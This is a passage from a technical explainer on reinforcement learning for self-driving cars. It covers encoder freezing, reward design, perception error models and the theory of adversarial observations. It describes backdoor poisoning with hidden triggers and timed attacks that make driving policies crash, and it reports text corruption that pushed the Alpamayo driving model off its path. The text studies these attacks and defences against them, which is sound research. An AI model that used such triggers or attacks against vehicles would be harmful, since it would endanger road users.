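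Dosovitskiy and colleagues offer several explanations. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and a realistic simulator is too slow for testing dozens of them. City driving also requires harder visual perception than the mazes and games where the algorithm had done well. Twelve days is also little training in a field where hundreds of millions of steps are common. Finally, the imitation policy trained with artificially varied images and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting, while the reinforcement learner had neither. Because of that last difference, we cannot tell how much of the poor generalisation came from the reward itself.

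The reinforcement learner did relatively well with pedestrians. In the new town, it drove an average of 2.55 kilometres between collisions with them, compared with 1.88 for the imitation policy. The researchers attribute this to the large penalty for such collisions. But the learner hit a static object every 230 metres, so a strong penalty for one kind of crash evidently didn't produce good perception overall.

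### Labels first, then reward

Two years later, a reward-trained policy won the camera-only track of a public competition in the same simulator. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued that reward is too weak a signal to train a large image network. They first trained the encoder on labels, including the class of each pixel and the state of the traffic lights. Then they froze the encoder, so that its weights no longer changed, and used reward to train only the later layers.

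Freezing the encoder was partly a way to save memory. The images had to be large because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. The algorithm learns from a store of about a million past steps, which would need 210 gigabytes with images that large. Storing the frozen encoder's features instead takes about a twentieth of the memory.

When Toromanoff and colleagues instead trained whole networks on reward alone, three different designs each crossed fewer than 10 per cent of intersections on average. They stopped these runs at 10 million steps, half the usual length, so the results don't prove that reward alone can't work. With a frozen encoder trained on all the labelled tasks, the policy crossed 61.9 per cent. Without the pixel labels, that fell to 41.6 per cent. The share of pedestrians the car passed safely also fell, from 76 to 63 per cent, probably because later layers can't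 respond well to pedestrians whom the features barely represent.

A frozen encoder can also face distribution shift. The researchers first collected labelled images from an autopilot that always stayed in the middle of the lane. When the learning policy drifted from the middle, the encoder received views unlike any in its training, and the policy drove poorly. Moving the camera around the autopilot while collecting the images largely fixed this.

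Good features don't guarantee safe driving either. In another test, the encoder was trained on all its labelled tasks, but the researchers replaced the reward for slowing near hazards with one for keeping a constant speed. Collisions still ended the drive and carried a one-point penalty. The car passed only 42 per cent of pedestrians safely, compared with more than 80 per cent under the full reward. So a car may hit a pedestrian whom its encoder represents well, because the reward didn't train the later layers to brake.

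An encoder can be partly frozen, and it can be trained without labels before it is frozen. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers of an encoder and lets the last one adapt. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns estimating a camera's motion, trains its encoder on reward before freezing it, but sets γ to 0 so that the encoder learns only from immediate reward.

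### What recent systems achieve

Reward-based training now produces much better driving than it did in 2017, usually after a long stage of imitation. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned from 3.1 million samples of expert driving. They then ran 64 copies of the CARLA simulator in parallel, for 100 million steps, to learn corrections to the model's planned path. The imitation model completed none of 36 long, difficult routes successfully, but after reinforcement learning the success rate was 25 per cent.

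On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, the improvement was much smaller. The best version succeeded on 69.5 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for SimLingo, an imitation policy with a similar design. The version built on the same pretrained model as SimLingo was better at giving way (69 per cent against 53) but worse at emergency braking (83 against 88) and at obeying traffic signs (68 against 83). Shi and colleagues froze the vision encoder to save computing power, so training by reward can't have removed information about signs from the encoder's features. The policy may have learned to give that information less weight, though differences in pretraining could also explain the result.

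Gao and colleagues went further and let reward change one of their encoders. They used labels to train the parts that detect lanes and other road users, then froze those parts, partly because the goals of perception and planning may conflict. A separate image encoder kept learning, alternating between reward and imitation of human drivers. In simulated scenes that it hadn't seen in training, the resulting policy collided a third as often as imitation-based policies.

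How much freezing reduces accuracy seems to depend on the encoder. In *ReDrive* (2026), training the encoder along with the planner raised a planning score from 85.7 to 89.2. But *FROST-Drive* (2026) reports that a frozen encoder from a 72-billion-parameter model did better than a conventional encoder that kept learning. Neither comparison is presented as reinforcement learning, so they don't show how training by reward would affect the same encoders.

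### Simulated images and real ones

A policy trained in a simulator can rely on details of the simulated images that real cameras don't reproduce. It can also fail when moved from one simulated town to another. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained a policy in a single US-style town, it crossed 2.4 per cent of intersections in an unfamiliar European one, where traffic lights stand in different positions. Training in three towns, one of them European, raised this to 58.4 per cent.

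Gao and colleagues argue that simulators based on game engines don't produce realistic sensor data. They instead reconstruct recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, soft-edged blobs to real video and then renders the scene from new positions. *REAP* (2026) uses the same kind of simulator to train a parking policy for transfer to the real world.

The images are realistic only near the recorded route. After a collision or a large deviation, the reconstruction tends to produce noisy images, so the researchers end the drive at that point. The policy therefore gets little practice at recovering from a serious mistake. The other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so they don't brake for it even when a real driver would.

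### Perfect lists and realistic errors

A policy that receives a list of objects avoids the problem of unrealistic images, but the list can be unrealistically complete. Shi and colleagues point out that much of the earlier closed-loop work trained planners on perfect object data and maps. In such a simulator, the list can include a pedestrian hidden from the car's cameras behind a parked van, so the policy learns that a gap in the list means an empty street.

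Suppose that a pedestrian steps out on 10 per cent of approaches to the van and the real detector misses one in five of them. If there are no false alarms, the chance that someone is there when the list is empty is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 per cent. With the collision penalty of 10 from the earlier example, driving on is still the better action. With a penalty of 1,000, the car should brake whenever that chance is above 0.3 per cent, so it should brake here. A policy trained only on perfect lists will drive on in both cases, because an empty list was never wrong during its training.

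A perception error model adds such mistakes to the simulation without simulating the sensors themselves. If W is the true list of objects, M is the error model and π is the policy, each step works as follows:

observation = M(W)

action = π(observation)

reward = R(W, action)

Because the reward uses the true list, the car still pays the full penalty for hitting a pedestrian whom the error model has removed.

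To build M, engineers run the real detector on labelled recordings and compare its output with the labels. They record how often it misses an object and how far off its position estimates are, separately for different distances, directions and degrees of occlusion. They also account for the object's type and size, since a lorry is easier to detect than a child. During simulation, M uses these statistics to delete some objects and move others.

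The errors also need realistic timing. Suppose a detector working at 10 frames per second misses a pedestrian in 20 per cent of frames. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If each miss instead has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or nearly 8 per cent. A policy can handle brief misses by remembering the last few frames, but that may not help when the detector misses a pedestrian for a full second. Some models therefore use hidden states that persist over time, such as "detected" and "lost", instead of drawing each error independently.

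Engineers can use a perception error model to train a policy or to test a finished one, and it runs much faster than a full sensor simulation. But it reproduces only the kinds of error found in the recordings it was built from. If the recordings contain no snow or deliberate attacks, such as a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian, the model will leave out the errors these cause. To prepare a policy for attacks, engineers need to choose the errors that do the most damage, as in adversarial training. The model also doesn't suit a policy that works directly from images, since there is no object list to alter.

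### What the reward leaves out

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One of its checks is for missing attributes, because a reward function that leaves out an outcome gives the same reward whether or not that outcome occurs. The paper isn't about perception, but the same point applies to an encoder that learns from reward. The 2017 CARLA reward covered speed, progress, collisions, the pavement and the opposite lane, but not traffic lights, so it gave the encoder no direct incentive to tell red from green.

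The size of a penalty also matters. For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space, and seven gave the crash a higher reward. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. If the penalty for a crash is so small, learning to recognise rare hazards does little to increase the reward an encoder is trained on.

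If the collision penalty is high from the start, a policy that can't yet perceive its surroundings well may correctly learn that its best option is not to move, and then it collects no experience from which to improve. The researchers suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

A perception error can also corrupt the reward. Gao and colleagues detect collisions with moving objects by checking whether the car overlaps a labelled box, so a cyclist whom the annotators missed may produce no penalty. The risk is greater if developers calculate rewards from the car's own detector on real roads. A missed pedestrian is then absent from both the observation and the reward, so a dangerously close pass counts as good progress, and more training would reinforce the mistake.

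### Hidden triggers

An attacker with access to the training process can cause errors on purpose. Demontis and colleagues describe backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data so that the policy behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. In their example, a car handles ordinary signs correctly but reacts strangely to a stop sign with a yellow sticker. In a related attack, the policy misbehaves in a rare but natural situation, such as meeting a yellow car, so the attacker doesn't need to put anything on the road.

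Both are hard to find by watching the car, because it drives as expected almost all the time. A test drive reveals the fault only if it includes the trigger. Both also differ from the adversarial patterns in the previous section, which exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves.

Reinforcement learning lets attackers target the reward as well as the camera images. Duckietown, a platform for robotics research and teaching, summarises a simulator study by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir that tested both attacks on a lane-following policy. Altered images made the policy drive in circles, and tampering with the reward made it drive the wrong way along the road. The attacks visibly degraded the driving and planted no hidden trigger, but they show that corrupting either the images or the reward can change what a policy learns.

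If a developer freezes the encoder before reinforcement learning, a false reward can change only the later layers, but any trigger already in the encoder will persist through all the later training. A developer who downloads a pretrained encoder depends on the data and security of whoever trained it.

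## How a disturbed observation becomes a dangerous action

A backdoor requires access to the training process, but an attacker can also disturb the observations of a trained policy while the car is driving. Bad weather or a faulty sensor can do the same by accident. The policy then computes its action from a wrong observation, and the car carries out that action on a real street.

The harm from a disturbed observation depends on which action follows, where the car is when it acts, and whether accurate observations arrive in time for it to recover. An error that makes a car brake on an empty road may delay it by a few seconds, while an error of the same size halfway through a left turn can cause a crash.

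### A model of false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, in which p(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It adds an adversary, a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), before the policy receives it. In one step of driving, with ~ meaning a random draw:

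a ~ π(·|ν(s))

s′ ~ p(·|s, a)

The policy chooses an action based on the disturbed observation ν(s), but the outcome of that action depends on the true state s. If ν makes a street with a pedestrian look empty, the policy picks an action that suits an empty street, and the car can hit the pedestrian. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

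The adversary can only choose from B(s), the set of false states allowed when the true state is s. Without that restriction, it could make every street look the same, and no policy could do anything useful. For a position sensor with a known accuracy, B(s) might contain every position within half a metre of the true one. The adversary represents the worst error possible within these limits, so the model covers natural faults as well as attacks, although most natural faults will do less harm than the worst case.

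The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) differs from ordinary partial observation, where errors follow fixed probabilities. A camera that misses one pedestrian in five at random will do so mostly when the car is in no danger of hitting anyone, but an adversary can hide a pedestrian at the moment when doing so causes the most harm. The SA-MDP also differs from the older robust Markov decision process, in which the policy receives the true state but the environment behaves unexpectedly, as when the road is icy.

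### Calculating the worst case

Suppose that the policy π is fixed, as it is in a car already on the road. Let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from state s when the adversary does as much harm as it can. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that it satisfies this equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The bracket contains the reward for one step plus the discounted worst-case value of the state the car reaches. The two sums average this over the actions the policy might take when it receives the false state ŝ and over what might happen after each action. The minimum then picks the ŝ that gives the lowest average. If we start with any guess for Ṽ and keep applying the right-hand side, the guess converges to the correct value.

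On the street with the parked van, the car again receives a reward of 1 for each second of progress and −10 for a collision, with γ = 0.9. The pedestrian has stepped out, and the car will hit them in the third second unless it brakes. For simplicity, we assume that braking in any of the three seconds prevents the collision and leaves a return of about 7.3. The policy brakes if the observation contains a pedestrian and otherwise drives on, and the adversary can hide the pedestrian from the observation.

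- In the third second, hiding the pedestrian gives −10.
- In the second, it gives 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.
- In the first, it gives 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2.

By hiding the pedestrian, the adversary therefore lowers the value from 7.3 to −6.2. The drop comes from the collision two seconds later. In the first second, hiding the pedestrian increases the reward, because the car receives a reward of 1 for driving on and 0 for braking. An adversary that minimised only the immediate reward would leave the pedestrian visible.

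When the driving policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is a Markov decision process in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the car's. Researchers can therefore train an attacker by reinforcement learning, just as they train the driver.

### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as any other in every state, and it doesn't need to act at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed that neither property is guaranteed in an SA-MDP. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary swaps the observations, because it then takes the wrong action in every state. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random does better, since false observations can't affect it.

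The van example helps explain why a best policy may not exist. Suppose the adversary can make an empty street look occupied and an occupied street look empty. The best policy is to brake whatever the observation if there is a pedestrian, and never to brake if the street is empty and will stay empty. No policy can do both, because the observation no longer distinguishes the two streets. Without an adversary, the policy could respond to each street separately, and improving its behaviour on one would not worsen its behaviour on the other.

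Developers then have to choose a compromise, such as weighting each state by how often it occurs. The proof covers only memoryless policies, which act on the current observation alone. A policy that remembers the last few seconds might do better, since a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago can't have vanished. The analysis also assumes the adversary always responds to the same state in the same way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues left for future work the case where the adversary changes over time.

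### A limit on the lost value

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much value the adversary can remove. If V(s) is the policy's ordinary value, then:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max

R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when a false state ŝ from B(s) replaces the true state s. For a policy that only chooses between braking and driving on, D_TV is the change in the probability of braking, so a drop from 95 to 94 per cent gives a D_TV of 0.01.

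The table shows the limit for that small change. A return always lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so no adversary can reduce it by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), which is in the last column.

| γ | Limit on lost value when D_TV = 0.01 | Largest loss possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 R_max | 20 R_max |
| 0.95 | 7.62 R_max | 40 R_max |
| 0.99 | 198 R_max | 200 R_max |

The limit rules out most of the possible damage at γ = 0.9 but almost none at γ = 0.99, and driving usually needs the higher value. If a policy makes ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds away keeps about 4 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and 74 per cent at γ = 0.99. A policy that plans across a junction must account for collisions several seconds ahead, so the limit is nearly useless for it.

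A large penalty for rare events makes the limit loose even at γ = 0.9. In the van example, R_max is 10, so the limit is 18.2. Driving on along an empty road gives a return of 10, and hitting the pedestrian in the third second gives −6.2, a difference of 16.2. The formula therefore can't rule out a loss as large as a crash, even though the policy's action probabilities never change by more than one percentage point. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 would make drivers safer but would also make the limit 100 times larger.

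The limit grows so quickly because an error can happen at any step and affect many later ones. It covers the worst case, so a high limit doesn't mean that the real loss is high. D_TV is also a crude measure for policies that don't act at random. For those it is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes at all, so a tiny steering correction counts as much as a swerve into oncoming traffic. In practice, the formula gives developers a training goal, which is to keep action probabilities nearly the same when the observation is slightly wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a training penalty on that idea.

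### From every frame to a few chosen moments

The experiments began before this theory. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested policies that played four Atari games from screen images. They altered every frame with the kind of small, coordinated change that misleads image classifiers. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more.

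That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so the change disappears when a computer saves the image. The result shows how sensitive these networks were, but an attacker could not achieve it by putting something in front of a camera. Another version of the attack, which changed only a few pixels but by large amounts, is closer to a phantom obstacle on a road. In Pong, it created a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

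Huang and colleagues also used one policy to compute changes to the observations, then applied them to another policy trained separately on the same game. These black-box attacks did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games. The researchers suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy in a similar way, though they didn't test this.

In the same year, Lin and colleagues attacked only some of the steps. According to *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), the attack starts when the policy's measured preference for one action over the others passes a threshold. In Pong, many moves are equally good while the ball is far away, but usually only one is right when the ball is close, so a single disturbed frame can then lose the point.

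Driving has similar moments, and Fan and colleagues looked for them in an unprotected left turn, where a car must cross traffic at a junction without lights. In the traffic simulator SUMO, they used reinforcement learning to train a second policy to choose when to disturb the driving policy's observations. Its reward depended only on collisions. Rewarding it for lowering the driving policy's return might have taught it to slow the car down instead.

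At medium traffic density, the four driving policies crashed in 0 to 20 per cent of trips without an attack and in 88 to 98 per cent under a timed attack. The timed attack disturbed an average of 2 to 3.5 steps per trip, out of a maximum of 30. Attacking at every step disturbed 17 to 23 steps and caused collisions in 79 to 100 per cent of trips, so the extra disturbances added little. In light traffic, the timed attack caused collisions in 64 to 84 per cent of trips.

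So few steps are enough partly because the car cannot stop immediately. It can travel at up to 15 metres per second and brake at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, so stopping from full speed takes about 15 metres and two seconds. If a false observation makes the car enter the junction in front of another vehicle, an accurate observation at the next step may come too late to prevent a collision.

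Fan and colleagues also tested an attack that directly replaced the car's acceleration command. It caused collisions in 94 to 100 per cent of the medium-density trips, only slightly more than disturbing the observations did. For these policies, altering the observation at the right moment is therefore almost as dangerous as taking over the pedals. One of the four policies, FNI-RL, came from a method designed for safe driving. It crashed in only 2 per cent of trips without an attack, but in 89 to 94 per cent under attack.

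### How good the attacker is

A failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is robust, because a better attacker might succeed. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) tested policies on a left turn and on merging from a slip road, with a limit of four disturbances per trip. When their attacker learned from scratch, it made one left-turning policy crash in 39 per cent of trips, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. When the attacker first learned from earlier successful attacks, the same policy crashed in about 80 per cent of trips, and the standard deviation fell below one percentage point.

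A developer who had tried only the simpler attacker could have concluded that the policy usually survives attacks. Across both tasks and three driving policies, the improved attacker caused collisions in 56 to 82.5 per cent of trips, compared with 0 to 2 per cent without an attack. It made one policy crash in 80 per cent of left turns. Against the merging policy trained with the same algorithm, however, it caused collisions in 56 per cent of trips, while the simpler attacker caused them in 66 per cent. A safety test should therefore use several attackers and report the worst result.

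The driving policies in both studies were also fairly easy targets. Each was trained for only 12,000 steps in the 2024 study and 14,000 in the 2025 study. These totals aren't directly comparable with the millions of steps in the CARLA experiments, because a short list of numbers is much easier to learn from than camera images. But even without an attack, one of the 2024 policies crashed in 32 per cent of trips in light traffic. The 2025 attackers were also trained for 512,000 steps, more than 36 times as many as the driving policies. Longer training might produce a policy that keeps more distance from other cars and so has more room for error, but neither study tested this.

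### Disturbing an image or a text input

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disturbed the scene instead of changing the policy's input directly. Their policy drove a car round a track in CarRacing, a simple game with an overhead view. The researchers placed a rectangular pattern on the ground beside the track and adjusted it to guide the car to a position they chose within 25 steps.

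A fixed pattern has to keep working as the car moves. When the policy reacts to it, the car turns, and the pattern appears in a different place and at a different angle in the next image. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict how the scene would change after each action and chose a pattern that would work over the whole sequence. It lowered the total reward by 18 per cent on a straight section and 32 per cent on both a left and a right bend. Random patterns lowered it by 0 to 11 per cent.

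The pattern was easy to see, since its pixels could change by up to 90 per cent of the brightness range. When the limit was 10 per cent, the pattern altered the car's actions on the straight section no more than a random pattern did. It was also less effective when partly out of view. The attacker had full knowledge of the policy, and there were no other vehicles, so the test measured how far the car could be driven off course but not how often it would crash.

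More recently, *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model much closer to commercial development. The researchers left the camera images unchanged and corrupted only the model's text input, using wrong capital letters, scrambled words and altered characters. A speech-recognition system in a car could produce some of these errors by accident.

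In a closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded scenes, the researchers applied one random corruption each time they ran the model, without searching for the most harmful one. They counted an attack as successful if, for several steps in a row, the car was further from the recorded path than with clean text by more than a set amount. By that measure, the attack succeeded in 72 per cent of scenes for the first Alpamayo model and 48 per cent for version 1.5. The researchers report that successful attacks typically introduced new safety violations, such as collisions or driving in the wrong lane, though a wider deviation doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

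Teymoorianfard and colleagues link version 1.5's greater resistance to its reinforcement-learning stage, which the first model lacks. The evidence for this link is weak because the versions differ in other ways, such as version 1.5's ability to accept navigation commands. The researchers also found signs that successful attacks on version 1.5 were more dangerous. When an attack changed the model's written explanation in open-loop tests, version 1.5's predicted collision rate tended to rise, while the first model's tended to fall slightly.

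Changes in the explanation and changes in the path were only weakly related, and sometimes one changed a lot while the other hardly moved. An engineer therefore can't assume that a sensible explanation comes with a safe path. Simple text cleaning, such as correcting spelling against a short word list, cut the success rate of open-loop attacks on the explanation from 84 to 43 per cent. But it only deals with errors in the text and would not help with a misleading camera image.

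### A driver that ignored the disturbance

By contrast, *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a 2024 conference poster by He and Mori, reports an attack that almost never succeeded. The target was a simple driving agent trained by Q-learning in TORCS, a racing simulator. When the car was off-centre in a turn, the attack shifted its angle and position readings in the direction most likely to cause a crash.

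He and Mori attribute this mainly to the car's coarse steering. The car could choose from only five steering values (0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5), so a small change in a reading usually left its choice the same. When they instead moved the chosen action to the next steering value, the attack succeeded in about 60 per cent of runs with one trigger and 78 per cent with a more sensitive one.

Having few actions can't be the whole explanation. The Atari policies also chose from a short list of actions, and those trained to estimate the Q-function were the most vulnerable of the three types Huang and colleagues tested. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues studied a motorway driver with five actions, such as "change lane to the left" and "accelerate", and another with continuous steering and acceleration.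 They found that attacks could reduce the reward by 60 per cent or more.

Zhang, Azad and colleagues repeatedly queried the policy to find a harmful disturbance at each step, whereas He and Mori used disturbances of a fixed size and direction. A fixed disturbance often fails to change the action, but a search can find a combination of inputs that does. When a coarse policy's action does change, the jump is large, for example from a steering value of 0.1 to 0.5. He and Mori's result is therefore good evidence that a simple controller can tolerate some sensor errors, but weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

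The table compares the experiments so far. The outcomes are not on a common scale.

| Work | Simulator and task | Input altered | Attacker's knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Four Atari games | Screen images, every frame | White-box and black-box | White-box: score often down by half or more |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | CarRacing, one car on a track | View from above, through a pattern beside the track | White-box | Reward down 18–32% |
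| Zhang, Azad and colleagues | highway-env, motorway lane changes | Positions and speeds | Black-box | Reward down 60% or more |
| He and Mori | TORCS, a standard track | Angle and position readings | Fixed disturbance, not adapted to the policy | Almost no successful attacks |
| Fan and colleagues (2024) | SUMO, left turn | Speeds, directions and distances, at two to four steps | Black-box by the paper's description, but with gradient methods | Collisions in 64–98% of trips (0–32% without attack) |
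| Fan and colleagues (2025) | SUMO, left turn and merging | The same kind of list, at about three steps | Attack uses the driving policy | Collisions in 56–82.5% of trips (0–2% without attack) |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | AlpaSim, 50 recorded scenes | Text only | Black-box | Sustained path deviation in 72% and 48% of scenes |

It is safer to read the results of the 2024 left-turn study and its 2025 version as attacks by someone with inside knowledge of the driving policy. In the 2024 study, Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box and assume that the attacker doesn't know the policy's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small input changes. But both of their methods for creating disturbances need gradients, and they don't name a substitute network that could supply them. The 2025 version uses the driving policy itself to create the disturbance.

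### What a list of numbers leaves out

Four of the seven experiments altered a short list of numbers. In the left-turn studies, the list contained the car's own speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles. In a real car, a perception network would have to produce most of these numbers from sensor data. The attackers bypassed that step by changing the numbers directly, so the experiments measure how the policy responds to bad information, not how the perception network responds to an attack.

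To include perception, we could define the set of false states differently. If x is the sensor data in state s, F is the perception network and δ is a change that an attacker or the weather could make to that data, then:

B(s) = all possible values of F(x + δ)

This set could be smaller than the one in the experiments. Someone with a printed pattern might hide one vehicle or shift its bounding box, but would probably struggle to make small, precise changes to the speeds of six vehicles at once. Many cars also combine several sensors and track objects over time, which makes some sudden changes less plausible.

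The set could also contain much worse errors. The left-turn attacks changed each number by a limited amount and never removed a vehicle from the list. Real detectors miss some vehicles entirely, and the OpenPilot tests produced distance errors of tens of metres. A policy could withstand every small change to its list and still drive into a vehicle the detector missed.

The size of a "small" change also depends on how engineers scale the policy's inputs. In the 2025 study, the limit on changes was between 0.05 and 0.1. If a policy's input represented 200 metres as 1, a change of 0.05 would be an error of 10 metres, enough to make an unsafe gap at a junction appear safe. Stating the limit in metres and metres per second would make the results much easier to compare with the errors of real sensors.

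The high collision rates therefore apply only once an attacker can already produce the required false numbers. Suppose that a pattern on a vehicle causes the required perception error in 60 per cent of frames, and that three such errors in a row cause a crash 96 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a crash is 0.6³ × 0.96, or about 21 per cent. If an error always lasts for all three frames once it starts, the chance is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 58 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the chance of a crash depends on the perception network, even when the policy stays the same.

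The image-based experiments don't fill this gap, because a game screen or a simple view from above is far easier to interpret than a street, and the Alpamayo test did not alter the camera images. None of the seven experiments sends a disturbed camera image through a trained perception network to a DRL policy driving among other vehicles. The experiments are strong evidence that policies can turn false information into dangerous actions, but they don't measure how often an attacker on a real street could supply that information.

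### Lost reward and actual crashes

Three of the experiments report lost reward or score instead of crashes. This can mislead, because two attacks in the left-turn study reduced reward by similar amounts but led to very different crash rates. Without an attack, one of the study's policies earned an average reward of 25.7 and crashed in 10 per cent of trips. When Fan and colleagues pushed it towards randomly chosen actions at nearly every step, the reward fell to 16.9 and the car crashed in 46 per cent of trips. Under the timed attack, the reward was only slightly lower, at 15.7, but the car crashed in 96 per cent of trips.

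The two attacks lowered the reward in different ways. The random attack cut the car's average speed from 13.1 to 9.8 metres per second, which accounted for part of the lost reward. The timed attack left the speed about the same, at 13.5 metres per second, but made the car crash. Slow driving and crashing are interchangeable losses in the reward function, which adds as much as 1 for each step at full speed and subtracts only 1 for a collision. A crash also ends the trip and the chance to earn more reward, but a test that reported only the reward would still make the two attacks look about equally serious.

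Neither the 60 per cent loss on the motorway nor the 32 per cent loss on the racetrack can be converted into a crash rate. To assess safety, researchers should report collisions, near misses and impact speed separately from the reward.

### When someone alters the steering

Attackers can also leave the observation correct and change the car's controls. Because the policy still receives accurate information, the test shows whether it can recover after a wrong movement.

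*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared three drivers on a simulated motorway in CARLA. The first was the simulator's autopilot, a modular driver that plans a path and follows it with a feedback controller. The other two learned to drive by reinforcement learning. One received images in which each pixel had a class label instead of a colour, and the other received eight numbers, such as the car's speed and its deviation from the planned direction. Before the attacks, all three completed 30 test drives without a collision.

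The attacker had no access to the drivers' internal parameters and changed the steering only during risky manoeuvres, such as overtaking. The modular driver was very stable under small disturbances but highly vulnerable to large ones. The image-based driver was less precise in normal driving and under small disturbances but coped better with large ones. The driver with eight numbers stayed stable until the disturbances reached a certain size, then got much worse.

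The car's controls dampen a brief attack. Each steering command combines 90 per cent of the previous command with 10 per cent of the new adjustment. If an attacker adds 0.5 to the adjustment for one step of a tenth of a second, the steering changes by only 0.05. Over five steps, the change grows to about 0.2 if the driver doesn't react. The number of steps an attacker needs therefore depends on the car's controls as well as its policy.

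The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes a driver more or less robust in general, because Wu and colleagues tested one motorway scenario and the modular driver differs from the two learned drivers in its whole design. But the learned drivers shared a training approach and still failed in different ways. They differed most in their observations, so the way the road is represented to a policy may affect how well it recovers, even when every observation is correct.

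## Errors in single predictions and errors in sequences

A missed pedestrian counts as one error in a test on labelled images and does not affect the next image. In a moving car, the same miss can change the policy's action and therefore the next image.

Supervised learning theory usually assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution in training and in use. A driving policy breaks both assumptions because its actions affect its later inputs. An error rate measured on recorded images is therefore not enough to predict how well a car will drive, which also depends on how long the drive lasts and how easily the car can return to a safe position after a mistake.

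### From one mistake in 10,000 to 36 bad steps

Behaviour cloning is the easiest case to analyse because the expert's action counts as the correct answer. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose that a drive has T steps, and that each step costs between 0 for perfect driving and 1 for the worst possible driving. Let ε be the share of steps on which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the expert's own drives. We can derive the bound by looking only at the first mistake:

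- Before its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do. The car is still in situations like the recorded ones, so the error rate from the recordings applies.
- If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most εₜ.
- After that mistake, the car may be in a situation that the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, which adds at most T.
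- Over the whole drive, the expected extra cost is at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets equals Tε, because ε is the average of the individual error rates.

If J(π) is the expected total cost of the cloned policy and J(π*) is that of the expert, then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, ε is 0.0001 and the bound on the extra cost is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06.

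At least 94 per cent of drives contain no mistake at all, so a short road test would probably find nothing wrong with this policy. The average reaches 36 bad steps per drive only if the other 6 per cent go wrong at every step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first one in those drives comes halfway through on average, and the bound falls to about 18.

This kind of growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as an input. The paper's formula applies to a sequence of zeros and ones where one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake flips them back. With ε = 0.0001 and 600 steps, it gives about 17 wrong outputs, close to the 18 above.

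### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

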